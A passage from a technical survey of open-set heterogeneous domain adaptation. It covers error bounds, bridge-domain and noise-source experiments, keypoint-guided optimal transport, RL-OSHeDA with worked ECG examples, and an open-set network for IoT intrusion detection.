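
Pham and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error for this design in their Theorem 1. In the notation used for the earlier error bound, it is

$$R_T \leq (1-\alpha)R_S + \bigl[U_T - (1-\alpha)U_S\bigr] + \sqrt{2}\,(1-\alpha)\,C\,\Bigl(\sqrt{D_z} + \sqrt{D_{zy}}\Bigr)$$

The terms are:

- $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the expected losses on the target and the source, each computed with that domain's own mapping and the shared classifier. *C* is the largest value that the loss can take.
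- The bracket is the earlier bound's open-set difference, which estimates the loss on novel inputs, multiplied by the known share.
- $D_z = D_{JS}(P_S(z),\, P_{T,[k]}(z))$ compares the representations of the source with those of the known-class target inputs.
- $D_{zy} = D_{JS}(P_S(z,y),\, P_{T,[k]}(z,y))$ compares pairs of representation and label.

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) if they have no values in common.

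The two distances correct for using source quantities in place of target ones. The learner can't measure the loss on known-class target inputs, so it uses the source loss, and the resulting error depends on $D_{zy}$. It also can't measure the fraction of those inputs that the model accepts, so it uses the source fraction, and that error depends on $D_z$.

The table applies the theorem to the three mappings, counting each mistake as a loss of 1:

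| Target mapping | Source error | Open-set difference | $D_z$ | $D_{zy}$ | Upper bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 1.00 |

The learner can compute the source error and the open-set difference without target labels (if it knows α), but both are zero for all three mappings, and only the distances differ. To compute $D_z$, the learner has to know which target inputs belong to known classes, and for $D_{zy}$ it also needs their labels.

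### Why a shared feature space is easier

When source and target have the same features, one mapping *f* can serve both. For this case Pham and colleagues prove a simpler bound, their Proposition 3, which has no term for pairs of representation and label:

$$R_T \leq R_S + \sqrt{2}\,C\,\sqrt{D_{JS}(P_S(z),\, P_T(z))}$$

It applies to closed-set adaptation under covariate shift and assumes that the representation keeps all the information that source inputs carry about their labels. Under these conditions, a learner can reduce the target error without target labels by fitting the source and matching the distributions of representations.

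A shared mapping makes the swap harder. If a tracing occurs in both domains, training on the source labels determines where *f* maps it, and *f* maps it to the same place when it comes from the target. With two mappings, the source labels train only $f_s$ and the classifier, because the source loss does not depend on $f_t$.

The argument depends on inputs that occur in both domains, so Proposition 3 also seems to need support overlap, although it doesn't list this as a condition. Suppose the source inputs are at −1 (class A) and +1 (class B), and the target inputs are at 9 (class A) and 11 (class B). A flexible mapping could leave the source inputs in place and send 9 to +1 and 11 to −1. The representations then match perfectly and the source error is zero, so the bound is zero, but every target prediction is wrong.

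### How a few target labels help

One way to avoid a swap is to align the domains class by class, for instance by moving the average representation of paper tracings with diagnosis A towards that of archive recordings with diagnosis A. This requires knowing which paper tracings have diagnosis A, so Pham and colleagues consider labelled target data essential to avoid negative transfer.

Pseudo-labels alone can't replace them, for the same reason as in JAUA. After a swap, each cluster gets the label of the source class it was mapped onto, so the alignment loss is already zero.

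Pham and colleagues' bound for finite data, Theorem 2, accounts for this. It replaces the true labels in $D_{zy}$ with pseudo-labels and adds a term for their noise, the average divergence between the pseudo-labels and the true label probabilities at each representation. For the swapped mapping, the measured distance falls from 0.69 to zero, but the noise rises from zero to 0.69. The learner can't measure this increase without the true labels.

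Their method still uses pseudo-labels, because a few labels give a poor estimate of a distribution. They cite a result that the error in minimizing the divergence from samples is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_S} + 1/\sqrt{n_T}$, where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes. With 30 labelled tracings, $1/\sqrt{n_T}$ is 0.18, and with 3,000 it is 0.018. So the few true labels have to make the first pseudo-labels roughly right, and the many unlabelled tracings can then make the alignment more precise.

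Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Semi-Supervised Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation* (2023), study how source data and unlabelled target data can reduce the number of target labels needed. They explain why existing theory for a shared feature space doesn't carry over. That theory can treat its combined risk, like Λ in the earlier bound, as a constant, but with two feature spaces this risk changes with the mappings. Estimating the target error may then be impracticable without enough target labels.

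Their theory therefore starts from the set of possible target mappings. It gives each combination of mappings and classifier a transfer error rate, which measures how poorly the combination fits the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data, and discards combinations whose rate is too high. Choosing among the remaining mappings then takes fewer labels. In the three-cluster example, the source and the unlabelled target data reduce infinitely many linear mappings to six. A single label at 10 reduces the six to two, but without the other data it would leave infinitely many. The theory covers only closed sets, so it doesn't give the number of labels a learner needs when some clusters are novel.

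### Pushing novel representations away

Pham and colleagues' Proposition 1 is a lower bound on the target error:

$$R_T \geq (1-\alpha)R_{T,[k]} + \alpha\,U_S - \sqrt{2}\,\alpha\,C\,\sqrt{D_{JS}(P_S(z),\, P_{T,k+1}(z))}$$

$R_{T,[k]}$ is the loss on known-class target inputs. The divergence is between the representations of the source and those of the novel class.

If α is 10% and the model accepts 95% of the archive, the second term is 0.095. If the novel tracings also have the same distribution of representations as the archive, the last term is zero. The model then makes at least 95 errors per 1,000 tracings, even if it classifies every known one correctly, because it accepts 95 novel tracings as known.

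Training the model to classify the source correctly teaches it to accept source inputs, which raises $U_S$. Pham and colleagues conclude that the learner should instead keep the bound low by pushing the representations of novel inputs away from those of the known classes. If the two distributions do not overlap, the last term is 0.118, which is larger than 0.095, so the bound no longer rules out an error of zero.

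Even without a floor, the error can be high, because the classifier could still accept novel inputs that are far from every source input. The learner also has to choose which inputs to push. Under the shifted mapping, it would mistake the cluster at 10 for the novel class and push class A further away. The advice is therefore useful only if the target labels or other evidence have already ruled out such mappings.

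### Adapting without target labels

Without target labels, a learner has to assume something about how the domains relate, for example that the known classes have the same proportions in both. Suppose that the archive has 62.5% class A and 37.5% class B, and that the clusters at 10, 20 and 30 contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the target. The correct mapping puts the clusters at 10 and 20 on A and B in proportions of 62.5% and 37.5%, so it fits perfectly. The shifted mapping puts the clusters at 20 and 30 on A and B in proportions of 60% and 40%, which is almost as good. If a small label shift made the archive's proportions 60% and 40% instead, the shifted mapping would fit perfectly and the learner would choose it over the correct one.

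Another is that distances within a domain keep their pattern. If two diagnoses are close together in the archive and a third is far away, the same should be true of the paper tracings. This can identify classes whose spacing is uneven. It doesn't help in the three-cluster example, because the clusters at 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced, and swapping the first and last leaves every distance between classes the same.

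Paired data are stronger evidence. Each pair records the same case in both formats, without a diagnosis. In the example, two pairs, one linking a source input at −1 to a target input at 10 and the other linking +1 to 20, would rule out the wrong linear mappings as effectively as two labels. CLIP's image and text encoders also learned a common space from pairs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Latent Space Bridging*, use pairs that may come from neither the source nor the target distribution. They call this third dataset a bridge domain. In their main example, the source consists of labelled street photographs, and the target consists of unlabelled three-dimensional point clouds from a laser scanner. The bridge comes from vehicles that carry both a camera and a scanner. Their method, latent space bridging (LSB), trains a network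 for each format, combining four losses:

1. The source network learns to label every point in the source photographs.
2. A slowly updated copy of the source network predicts class probabilities for the photograph in each bridge pair. The target network learns to make the same predictions from the matching point cloud.
3. The two networks also learn to give the two halves of each pair similar representations.
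4. The target network pseudo-labels the target data, and training draws the average representation of each class in the target towards the average for that class in the source.

The error bound behind LSB never compares inputs from different formats directly:

$$R_T \leq R_S + L\,G + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{SB} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{BT} + \lambda_S + \lambda_T$$

*G* is the average distance between the representations of paired inputs, and *L* is a constant. The term $d_{SB}$ compares source photographs with bridge photographs, and $d_{BT}$ compares bridge point clouds with target point clouds. Each λ is the lowest combined error that one network can reach on the two datasets in its format.

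The bound assumes that the error rates of the two networks differ by at most *L* times *G* on the bridge data. This is a strong assumption because LSB has a separate classifier for each format, and the two classifiers could give different labels to the same representation. Step 2 encourages matching labels but doesn't guarantee them.

Yang and colleagues tested eight combinations of driving datasets in both directions. They measured the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the number of points in both the predicted and the true region of a class divided by the number in either, averaged over the classes.

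| Method | Extra information about the target | Photographs to point clouds (mIoU, %) | Point clouds to photographs (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDSPP | Labels for about 5% of the target | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Source network's predictions passed through the bridge | Unlabelled bridge pairs | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| LSB | Unlabelled bridge pairs | 51.4 | 39.7 |
| xMUDA | Pairs within the source and the target | 63.7 | 62.3 |
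| Target network trained on target labels | All target labels | 76.4 | 77.9 |

The bridge alone accounts for most of LSB's score, and the additional training adds about 7 points in each direction. CDSPP, an earlier heterogeneous method, scored low, but it was designed for classification and works on features extracted in advance, while this task requires a label for every point, so its low scores aren't evidence that pairs are better than labels. From photographs to point clouds, LSB fell furthest behind a network trained on all the target labels when the source was synthetic photographs and the target was real driving data, scoring 33.4% compared with 71.5%.

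A hospital could link the two feature spaces using patients whose ECGs exist in both formats, even without their diagnoses. It may be simpler to print some of the archive's labelled recordings on the hospital's paper and scan them, which would give the hospital labelled data in the target's format. That would leave only the ordinary background shift between the printed copies and the hospital's own tracings.

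LSB is a closed-set method. If the bridge included patients with a novel abnormality, the source network would still divide its probabilities among the known diagnoses, and the target network would learn to copy those probabilities. An open-set version would have to exclude such pairs or train the network to reject them.

### Random noise in place of source data

If the two mappings are learned separately, how much does the content of the source data matter? Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise May Contain Transferable Knowledge*, investigated this on about 330 closed-set tasks. They compared seven heterogeneous adaptation methods, including one by Fang and colleagues, with two classifiers trained only on the labelled target data. The targets were images with three labels per class and news articles with five. Yao and colleagues replaced the source data in increasingly drastic ways:

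| Source data | Tasks | Effect on target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, with class labels in the correct order or permuted | 62 | Almost none |
| Real data from a related or an unrelated dataset | 18 | Almost none for most methods |
| Real data mixed with 0% to 100% noise | 12 | Almost none, even at 100% |
| Pure noise of different kinds | 36 | Little difference between kinds |
| Pure noise generated in the shared representation space | 200 | Used to study why noise works |

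In the permuted tasks, all source examples of one class carried the label of another. Some of the unrelated tasks used photographs of objects as the source and Spanish news articles as the target. The noise usually came from normal distributions with a different mean for each class, and each noise class got the label of an arbitrary target class. The 36 tasks with different kinds of noise differed in the noise's mean, spread, number of samples, number of dimensions and type of distribution.

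Yao and colleagues attribute the result to two properties of the source. Its classes are easy to tell apart (discriminability), and its distribution is close to the target's in the shared space (transferability). The noise classes form separate groups. The labelled target examples link each target class to one group, and alignment then draws the unlabelled examples of that class towards the same group. This separates the target classes from each other, even though the groups have no meaning.

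To test this explanation, they measured a loss for each property and compared it with the improvement in accuracy over a network trained only on target labels. The Spearman correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, was −0.99 for both losses on the Spanish articles. On the images, it was −0.89 for discriminability and −0.88 for transferability. The negative signs mean that the improvement tended to be larger when the losses were lower.

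These correlations don't show that noise datasets with better discriminability lead to better results. Each is calculated across 60 points during training, using values averaged over 100 noise datasets. Training reduces both losses and usually raises accuracy, so the correlations would probably be strong even if neither property caused the improvement.

A control experiment gives better evidence about why permuted labels do no harm. Yao and colleagues split single datasets into a source and a target part and trained one shared mapping for both. The source data improved accuracy considerably when its labels were correct, but accuracy was extremely poor when they were permuted. A shared mapping can't send two similar images to different classes just because one comes from the source. With separate mappings, $f_s$ can send photographs of mugs to any region the classifier labels "lamp" without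 affecting $f_t$.

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Noise Adaptation*, give numerical results for noise on standard image datasets:

| Target data | Target labels per class | Target labels only (accuracy, %) | With noise (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, with all noise at a single point | 4 | 42.2 | 6.8 |
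| Caltech, 10 classes | 4 | 83.5 | 88.1–89.9 |

Without target labels, accuracy is close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, because nothing links the noise groups to the target classes. Putting all the noise at one point removes the separate groups and causes severe negative transfer. On the Caltech images, real product photographs from Amazon gave 90.1–92.2% accuracy, slightly more than noise, so most of the improvement in this test didn't depend on real source data.

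Much of the benefit may come from the unlabelled target data, which the classifiers trained only on target labels don't use. The 2026 paper also adds noise to seven semi-supervised methods, which already learn from unlabelled target data. On CIFAR-10, the noise raised the weakest method's accuracy from 56.1% to 76.9%, but raised the strongest method's accuracy, 85.5%, by less than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.5 points. So noise seems to help mainly when a method makes poor use of the unlabelled data.

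### What the noise results mean for novel classes

Every target input in these noise experiments belonged to a known class, so the experiments don't show whether a model trained with noise can reject a novel input. Alignment could make rejection harder, because it draws unlabelled inputs towards the noise groups and would draw novel inputs there too unless the method excluded them.

Given these results, a heterogeneous open-set method that does better than training on the target alone hasn't necessarily learned anything about ECGs from the archive. Replacing the archive with noise and keeping everything else the same would test this directly. If the HOS doesn't fall, the archive's content isn't contributing to the result.

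The archive could still help with known diagnoses that vary a lot. Suppose it contains a rare form of diagnosis A that is missing from the cardiologist's few labelled paper tracings. In a shared feature space, support overlap would let the learner recognize this form as known. With separate mappings, $f_t$ must also map the paper version close to the archive version. The source loss doesn't require this, so the learner may reject the patient as novel even though the archive has labelled examples of the same condition. A few bridge pairs showing the rare form in both formats would train $f_t$ to map the two versions close together, even if the pairs had no diagnosis labels.

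## Methods that handle different features and novel classes together

A method for this combined problem has to match target inputs to source classes using only a few target labels, and leave the novel inputs unmatched. Optimal transport matches inputs by moving mass from the source to the target, and it can leave some target inputs unmatched by moving only part of the mass. But it normally chooses matches that minimize the distance the mass moves, and the distance between a source input and a target input is undefined when the domains have different features.

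Gromov–Wasserstein transport avoids this problem by comparing distances within each domain. It looks for a plan under which inputs that are far apart in the source stay far apart in the target. *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a closed-set version of Office-31. The source photographs had features from one image network and the target photographs had features from another, with one labelled target image per class. Distances within the domains were too weak a guide, and using the source data lowered accuracy. A classifier that used the transported source data was right on 35.6% of the target images, compared with 60.6% for one trained on the labelled target images alone.

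### Matching inputs by their relation to labelled pairs

Gu and colleagues use the target labels as fixed points for the matching. The open-set version of their method works as follows:

1. Pair each labelled target input with the average of the source inputs of its class. They call the two halves of such a pair keypoints.
2. Describe every input by its distances to the keypoints in its own domain. A softmax turns these distances into relation scores that sum to one. For an input *x* and keypoint *u*, the score is

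$$r_u(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,u)/\tau}}{\sum_{v} e^{-d(x,v)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a tenth of the largest distance in that domain.

3. Set the cost of moving mass from a source input to a target input to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their relation scores. Both sets of scores refer to the same list of pairs, so they are comparable even though the inputs are not.
4. Give the target a total mass of 1 and the source a total mass of 1 − α, and find the cheapest plan that moves all of the source mass. A mask forces each source keypoint to send its mass to its own partner.
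5. Return "unknown" for the fraction α of unlabelled target inputs that receive the least mass.
6. Move each source input to the weighted average of the target inputs that received its mass. Train a classifier for the known classes on these moved inputs and the labelled target inputs.

Gu and colleagues solve step 4 by adding a dummy source point with mass α, which sends mass to the target inputs that the real source data don't reach. The problem then has the same form as ordinary transport, so existing algorithms can solve it.

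Suppose that the cardiologist has labelled one paper tracing for each of two diagnoses, and that τ is 1 for the hospital's data. A tracing with diagnosis 1 is at distance 1 from the labelled tracing for that diagnosis and at distance 4 from the other, so its relation scores are 0.95 and 0.05. A novel tracing is at distance 6 from both, and its scores are 0.5 and 0.5. In the archive, recordings with diagnosis 1 have scores of 0.99 and 0.01. With α = 20% and the known diagnoses equally common, the cheapest plan is:

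| Mass moved from | To diagnosis 1 (40% of target) | To diagnosis 2 (40%) | To novel tracings (20%) | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, diagnosis 1 | 40%, at a cost of 0.01 | 0%, at 0.57 | 0%, at 0.19 | 40% |
| Archive, diagnosis 2 | 0%, at 0.57 | 40%, at 0.01 | 0%, at 0.19 | 40% |
| Total received | 40% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

The novel tracings receive nothing, so the method returns "unknown" for exactly those tracings.

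If the hospital set α to 10%, the archive would send 90% of the mass. The known tracings can take only 80%, so the remaining 10% would go to half of the novel tracings, and the method would accept them. If the hospital set α to 30%, a tenth of its tracings would receive no mass despite having a known diagnosis, and the method would reject them along with the novel ones.

Even with a correct α, the method can make errors if the class proportions differ between the archive and the hospital. Suppose 60% of the archive has diagnosis 1, so the archive sends 48% from diagnosis 1 and 32% from diagnosis 2. The hospital's tracings with diagnosis 1 can take only 40%. The other 8% goes to novel tracings, because the transport cost per unit is 0.19 to those and 0.57 to tracings with diagnosis 2. The method then accepts 40% of the novel tracings and rejects a fifth of those with diagnosis 2.

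The relation scores measure how much closer an input is to one keypoint than to another, but they leave out how far it is from all of them. In the previous section's three-cluster example, the labels for classes A and B were at 10 and 20, and the novel cluster was at 30. Inputs at 20 and 30 are both 10 units closer to the label for class B than to the label for class A, so they have the same relation scores. The method therefore has no basis for moving mass from class B to one cluster rather than the other, and can't tell which is novel. Gu and colleagues note a related limitation, that the keypoints give little guidance for inputs far from all of them.

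### Results with α given and with α estimated

For the open-set tests, Gu and colleagues again used Office-31 with features from the two image networks. They used each of the three collections (Amazon, DSLR and webcam) as both source and target, which gave nine tasks. In the unlabelled target data, 67% of the images were novel. They estimated α with a method from positive-unlabelled learning, using the labelled target images as the positives.

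| Method | α used | OS\* (%) | UNK (%) | HOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the labelled target images | True value, 67% | 35.5 | 79.7 | 48.7 |
| Keypoint-guided transport | True value, 67% | 59.7 | 83.5 | 69.1 |
| Keypoint-guided transport | Estimates of about 40–60% | 67.5 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

The estimate of α was too low in every task, so the method rejected fewer images. This lowered UNK and raised OS\* by about the same amount, and HOS hardly changed. When Gu and colleagues set α by hand to values between 50% and 80%, the average HOS stayed between 65.5% and 69.9%.

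This tolerance depends heavily on the benchmark's large share of novel images. If α is set to 60% when it is actually 67%, the method has to accept at least a tenth of the novel images. If α were underestimated by the same seven percentage points in a hospital where it is actually 10%, the method would reject only 3% of the tracings and accept at least 70% of the novel ones.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With DSLR as both source and target, the transport method's HOS was 85.9%, compared with 72.6% for STN (soft transfer network), an earlier closed-set method that rejected its least confident predictions. On the three tasks with Amazon as the source, the transport method scored 50% to 59%, while STN scored 60% to 76%.

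Gu and colleagues tested the closed-set version with one, two and three labelled images per class, and the transport method's accuracy was 79.9%, 85.4% and 87.7%. Its lead over a classifier trained on the labels alone shrank as labels were added, so the source data help most when labels are scarcest. With three labels per class, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 86.2% when a fifth of the pairs joined different classes, and to 69.2% when half of them did. An occasional labelling mistake at a hospital would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

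### RL-OSHeDA: four losses

Gu and colleagues' method works with distances between the inputs as they are given. That suits features from a pretrained network, but two raw recordings of the same heartbeat can be far apart simply because one starts half a second later. RL-OSHeDA (representation learning for open-set heterogeneous domain adaptation), the method of Pham and colleagues, learns the representation instead. It trains one mapping per domain and a shared classifier with an output for "unknown", and its objective follows the error bounds in the previous section. It has four parts:

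- **Classification:** the cross-entropy loss on the labelled source inputs, multiplied by 1 − α, plus the same loss on the labelled target inputs.
- **Alignment:** the squared distance between the average source representation and the average representation of the target inputs from known classes, plus the same distance for each known class separately.
- **Separation:** the squared distance between the average representations of known and novel inputs. Training subtracts this term, so it pushes the two averages apart.
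- **Open-set difference:** an estimate of the loss on novel inputs, with a floor at zero.

Alignment and separation need to know which unlabelled target inputs are novel, and for this the method uses pseudo-labels.

Pham and colleagues compare averages because adversarial alignment of each class would require a discriminator per class, which makes training unstable when there are many classes. But an average can be a poor summary of the novel inputs. Suppose the known inputs have representations around 0, and two equally common novel abnormalities lie at −4 and +4. The average of the novel inputs is then also 0, so the separation term and its gradient are both zero, and the term doesn't push either abnormality away from the known inputs.

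The open-set difference is the only part of the objective that teaches the classifier to return "unknown". If $\bar\ell_S$ and $\bar\ell_T$ are the average cross-entropy losses on the source and target when "unknown" counts as the right answer for every input, it is

$$L_{osd} = \max\bigl(0,\; \bar\ell_T - (1-\alpha)\,\bar\ell_S\bigr)$$

The floor serves the same purpose as in Zhong and colleagues' method. It also stops the term from affecting training once the estimate reaches zero, and when this happens depends on α.

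Suppose that the true α is 10% and that $\bar\ell_S$ is 6, because the classifier gives archive recordings a probability of about 0.25% of being unknown. The hospital's known tracings have the same average loss. The table gives the value of the term before and after the classifier has learned to reject the novel tracings:

| α used in training | Average loss on novel tracings is 3 | Average loss on novel tracings is 0 |
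|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With the correct α, the term reaches zero exactly when the classifier rejects every novel tracing. If α is set to 5%, the term is already zero when the loss on novel tracings is 3, which means the classifier gives "unknown" a probability of only about 5%. If α is set to 30%, the term is still 1.2 when the classifier makes no mistakes on the novel tracings, and training can lower it by making the classifier reject tracings with known diagnoses.

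### Two stages and the pseudo-label rule

Before training, the two mappings are unrelated, so pseudo-labels for the hospital's tracings would be close to guesses. Pham and colleagues therefore train in two stages. They first use only the classification loss, so that the labelled examples roughly align the two domains. After a set number of passes through the data, they use all four losses.

At the start of the second stage, the classifier's "unknown" output has not yet been trained to recognize novel inputs, so the pseudo-label rule ignores it. The rule first labels each unlabelled target input with the known class that has the highest logit. It then changes the label to "unknown" for the fraction α of inputs whose highest logits are smallest.

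Here is the rule applied to ten tracings, two of which are novel:

| Tracing | True label | Logit, diagnosis 1 | Logit, diagnosis 2 | Pseudo-label, α = 20% | Pseudo-label, α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnosis 1 | 9.1 | 2.0 | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 1 |
| 2 | Diagnosis 2 | 1.2 | 8.8 | Diagnosis 2 | Diagnosis 2 |
| 3 | Diagnosis 1 | 8.4 | 1.5 | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 1 |
| 4 | Diagnosis 2 | 2.3 | 7.9 | Diagnosis 2 | Diagnosis 2 |
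| 5 | Diagnosis 1 | 7.2 | 3.1 | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 1 |
| 6 | Diagnosis 2 | 2.8 | 6.5 | Diagnosis 2 | Diagnosis 2 |
| 7 | Novel | 5.4 | 1.0 | Diagnosis 1 | Unknown |
| 8 | Diagnosis 2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | Diagnosis 2 | Unknown |
| 9 | Diagnosis 1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 10 | Novel | 3.8 | 2.2 | Unknown | Unknown |

With the correct α of 20%, the rule wrongly rejects tracing 9, a borderline case between two known diagnoses, and wrongly accepts tracing 7, a novel tracing that looks somewhat like diagnosis 1. The alignment loss then includes tracing 7 in the average for diagnosis 1.

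With α set too high, at 40%, the rule catches both novel tracings but also rejects two known ones. If these labels were the final answer, the HOS would be higher (86% compared with 64%), because it gives the novel tracings as a group the same weight as the known ones. The labels are more doubtful as training data, because half of the "unknown" group are known tracings and the separation loss pushes the group's average away from the known classes. Tracings 8 and 9 are also left out of the alignment, although they are the known tracings that need it most.

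RL-OSHeDA uses this rule only during training. At test time it picks the class with the highest of the *k* + 1 outputs, so the share of inputs it rejects can differ from α.

### Results on seven datasets

Pham and colleagues tested the method on 56 tasks from seven datasets of photographs, text and ECGs, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They estimated α with the same positive-unlabelled method that Gu and colleagues had used. The comparison included supervised learning on the few labelled target inputs alone, and Gu and colleagues' transport method in its 2022 version. The table gives HOS in per cent:

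| Dataset | RL-OSHeDA | Best other method | Target labels only | Keypoint-guided transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 and ILSVRC2012 (photographs) | 72.3 | 61.6 (STN) | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| ImageCLEF-DA (photographs) | 64.0 | 58.8 (SCT) | 58.6 | 40.7 |
| NUS-WIDE and ImageNet (photographs and text tags) | 80.0 | 71.1 (OSBP) | 69.4 | 55.2 |
| Office and Caltech-256 (photographs) | 78.2 | 75.7 (SCT) | 72.1 | 34.5 |
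| Wikipedia (text and images) | 63.1 | 58.4 (SCT) | 57.1 | 24.8 |
| Reuters (news articles in several languages) | 65.4 | 61.2 (SCT) | 58.5 | 11.3 |
| PTB-XL (ECGs) | 47.5 | 31.5 (OSBP) | 25.7 | – |
| Average | 67.2 | 59.9 (SCT) | 57.5 | 37.3 (six datasets) |

SCT, a closed-set heterogeneous method from 2022, did slightly better on average than supervised learning on the target labels. The other two closed-set heterogeneous methods, STN and SSAN, both averaged 57.4%, about the same as supervised learning, so using the source data brought them no overall gain.

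RL-OSHeDA's advantage over supervised learning comes mostly from rejecting novel inputs. Its average UNK is 75.8%, compared with 61.8% for supervised learning, while its OS\* is 61.2%, compared with 56.2%.

The ECG results are an extreme case. RL-OSHeDA had an OS\* of 44.3% and a UNK of 51.2%, compared with 44.5% and 18.1% for supervised learning. Adding the source ECGs and the new losses did not improve accuracy on the known diagnoses, but it nearly tripled the share of novel cases detected. Even so, if a hospital had 900 known and 100 novel tracings, with the known diagnoses equally common, the model would miss 49 of the novel ones and misclassify about 500 of the known ones.

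To find out which parts of the method matter, Pham and colleagues removed them one at a time on the Reuters articles:

| Version | OS\* (%) | UNK (%) | HOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.5 | 82.0 | 65.4 |
| Without separation | 52.6 | 75.4 | 61.9 |
| Without the open-set difference | 53.1 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| Without the two stages | 49.5 | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Without alignment | 51.1 | 68.0 | 58.2 |
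| Without any of the four | 51.9 | 66.7 | 58.3 |

Without alignment, the other parts add nothing, and most of the drop is in UNK. This fits the derivation of the open-set difference, which estimates the loss on novel inputs correctly only if the model accepts known inputs at the same rate in both domains. When the known classes aren't aligned, this term can push both known and novel inputs towards "unknown", or stop too early.

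The ablation keeps the source data, so it can't show whether their content matters, unlike Yao and colleagues' closed-set tests with noise.

Pham and colleagues also tested one, three and five labelled target inputs per class on CIFAR10 and ILSVRC2012. More labels generally helped every method, including those that don't use the source data.

### How fair is the comparison?

Pham and colleagues did not train all the methods in their comparison on the same data. OSBP was designed for a shared feature space and can't take source inputs with different features, so they trained it on the target data only. They did the same with DS3L (a semi-supervised method), simple pseudo-labelling and supervised learning. Any lead RL-OSHeDA has over these methods therefore reflects the benefit of both the source data and a better algorithm. Only STN, SSAN, SCT and the transport method had the same data as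 RL-OSHeDA.

Most of the comparison methods cannot return "unknown", so Pham and colleagues gave them the rule that RL-OSHeDA uses for its pseudo-labels. At test time, these methods reject exactly the estimated fraction α of inputs, choosing those with the lowest maximum logits. If the estimate is half of the true value, none of them can catch more than half of the novel inputs, however well it ranks them. RL-OSHeDA also depends on the estimate during training, but the fraction it rejects in its final predictions doesn't have to match the estimate.

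This may explain part of the gap on the ECGs. SSAN, SCT and supervised learning are different methods, but all three had a UNK of about 18%. A low estimate of α would produce this pattern, and Gu and colleagues got low estimates from the same estimator. Weak scores could also produce it. Comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share rejected, would separate the two explanations.

The reported results differ most for the transport method, which had an average HOS of 69.1% in Gu and colleagues' tests and 37.3% in Pham and colleagues'. Pham and colleagues attribute its weakness to difficulty in moving source data to the right target data. That is plausible for the Reuters articles, where its OS\* was only 8.6%. Relation scores carry over between domains only if the classes are spaced similarly in both. The spacing is probably similar when two image networks describe the same kinds of photograph,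 but it may not be for articles in two languages.

But different kinds of data can't be the whole explanation. The transport method scored 34.5% and STN 72.3% on Office and Caltech-256, which are collections of object photographs, like the data in Gu and colleagues' tests. In those tests, the transport method beat STN on average. Each team found its own method to be the best. The two papers used different features, classes and labelled examples, and the transport method may also depend on settings that Gu and colleagues examined on Office-31. Running both methods with their original code on the same features and labels would show how much of the difference comes from the setup.

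### The Open Set Dandelion Network

Computer security has the same combination of problems. Researchers have large labelled collections of attacks on ordinary computer networks, but little data on attacks against Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as smart fridges and weather stations. The two kinds of data describe traffic by different variables, and new kinds of attack keep appearing.

Wu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Open Set Dandelion Network for IoT Intrusion Detection*, propose a method for this case that uses no target labels. In their image of a dandelion, each known attack class is a compact tuft of representations, and novel attacks lie in the gaps between the tufts. Training has these parts:

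1. Two single-layer networks map the source and target records into a shared space.
2. For each source class, the method computes the average representation and the largest cosine distance between that average and any source record of the class. It assigns a target record to the nearest class if the record is within this distance, and otherwise treats it as unknown.
3. A loss pushes the class averages apart in angle, in both domains.
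4. The method treats the class averages in each domain as the corners of a graph, and trains the mappings to make the two graphs similar.
5. To make the classes compact, it repeatedly picks one random record per class. The mappings learn to make such random sets indistinguishable from the sets of averages.
6. It generates artificial points in the gaps between the source classes, and trains the classifier to label them "unknown".
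7. A "semantic correction" loss compares the classifier's average probabilities for each source class with those for each target class.

The rule in step 2 is sensitive to outliers because it uses the largest distance in each class. If every record of a class is within 18° of the average except one mislabelled record at 66°, the method accepts anything within 66°.

Step 2 also needs mappings that already put corresponding classes near each other. Nothing ensures this at first, and the method has no target labels to correct the mappings. The spacing of the classes in the step 4 graphs gives some evidence of which classes correspond, but evenly spaced classes could still be swapped, as in the three-cluster example. Wu and colleagues give no conditions under which their method avoids such swaps.

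They tested it on nine tasks. The sources were three collections of attacks on ordinary networks (NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017), and the targets were records from IoT devices (UNSW-BOTIOT, and a GPS tracker and a weather meter from UNSW-TONIOT). After feature selection, NSL-KDD has 31 variables and UNSW-BOTIOT has 10. The table gives average accuracy for naming the class of each record and for the easier task of telling attacks from normal traffic:

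| Method | Naming the class (%) | Attack or normal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SR-OSDA | 40.6 | 58.7 |
| AMS | 42.2 | 59.3 |
| PGL | 42.6 | 58.9 |
| Dandelion network | 63.5 | 72.2 |

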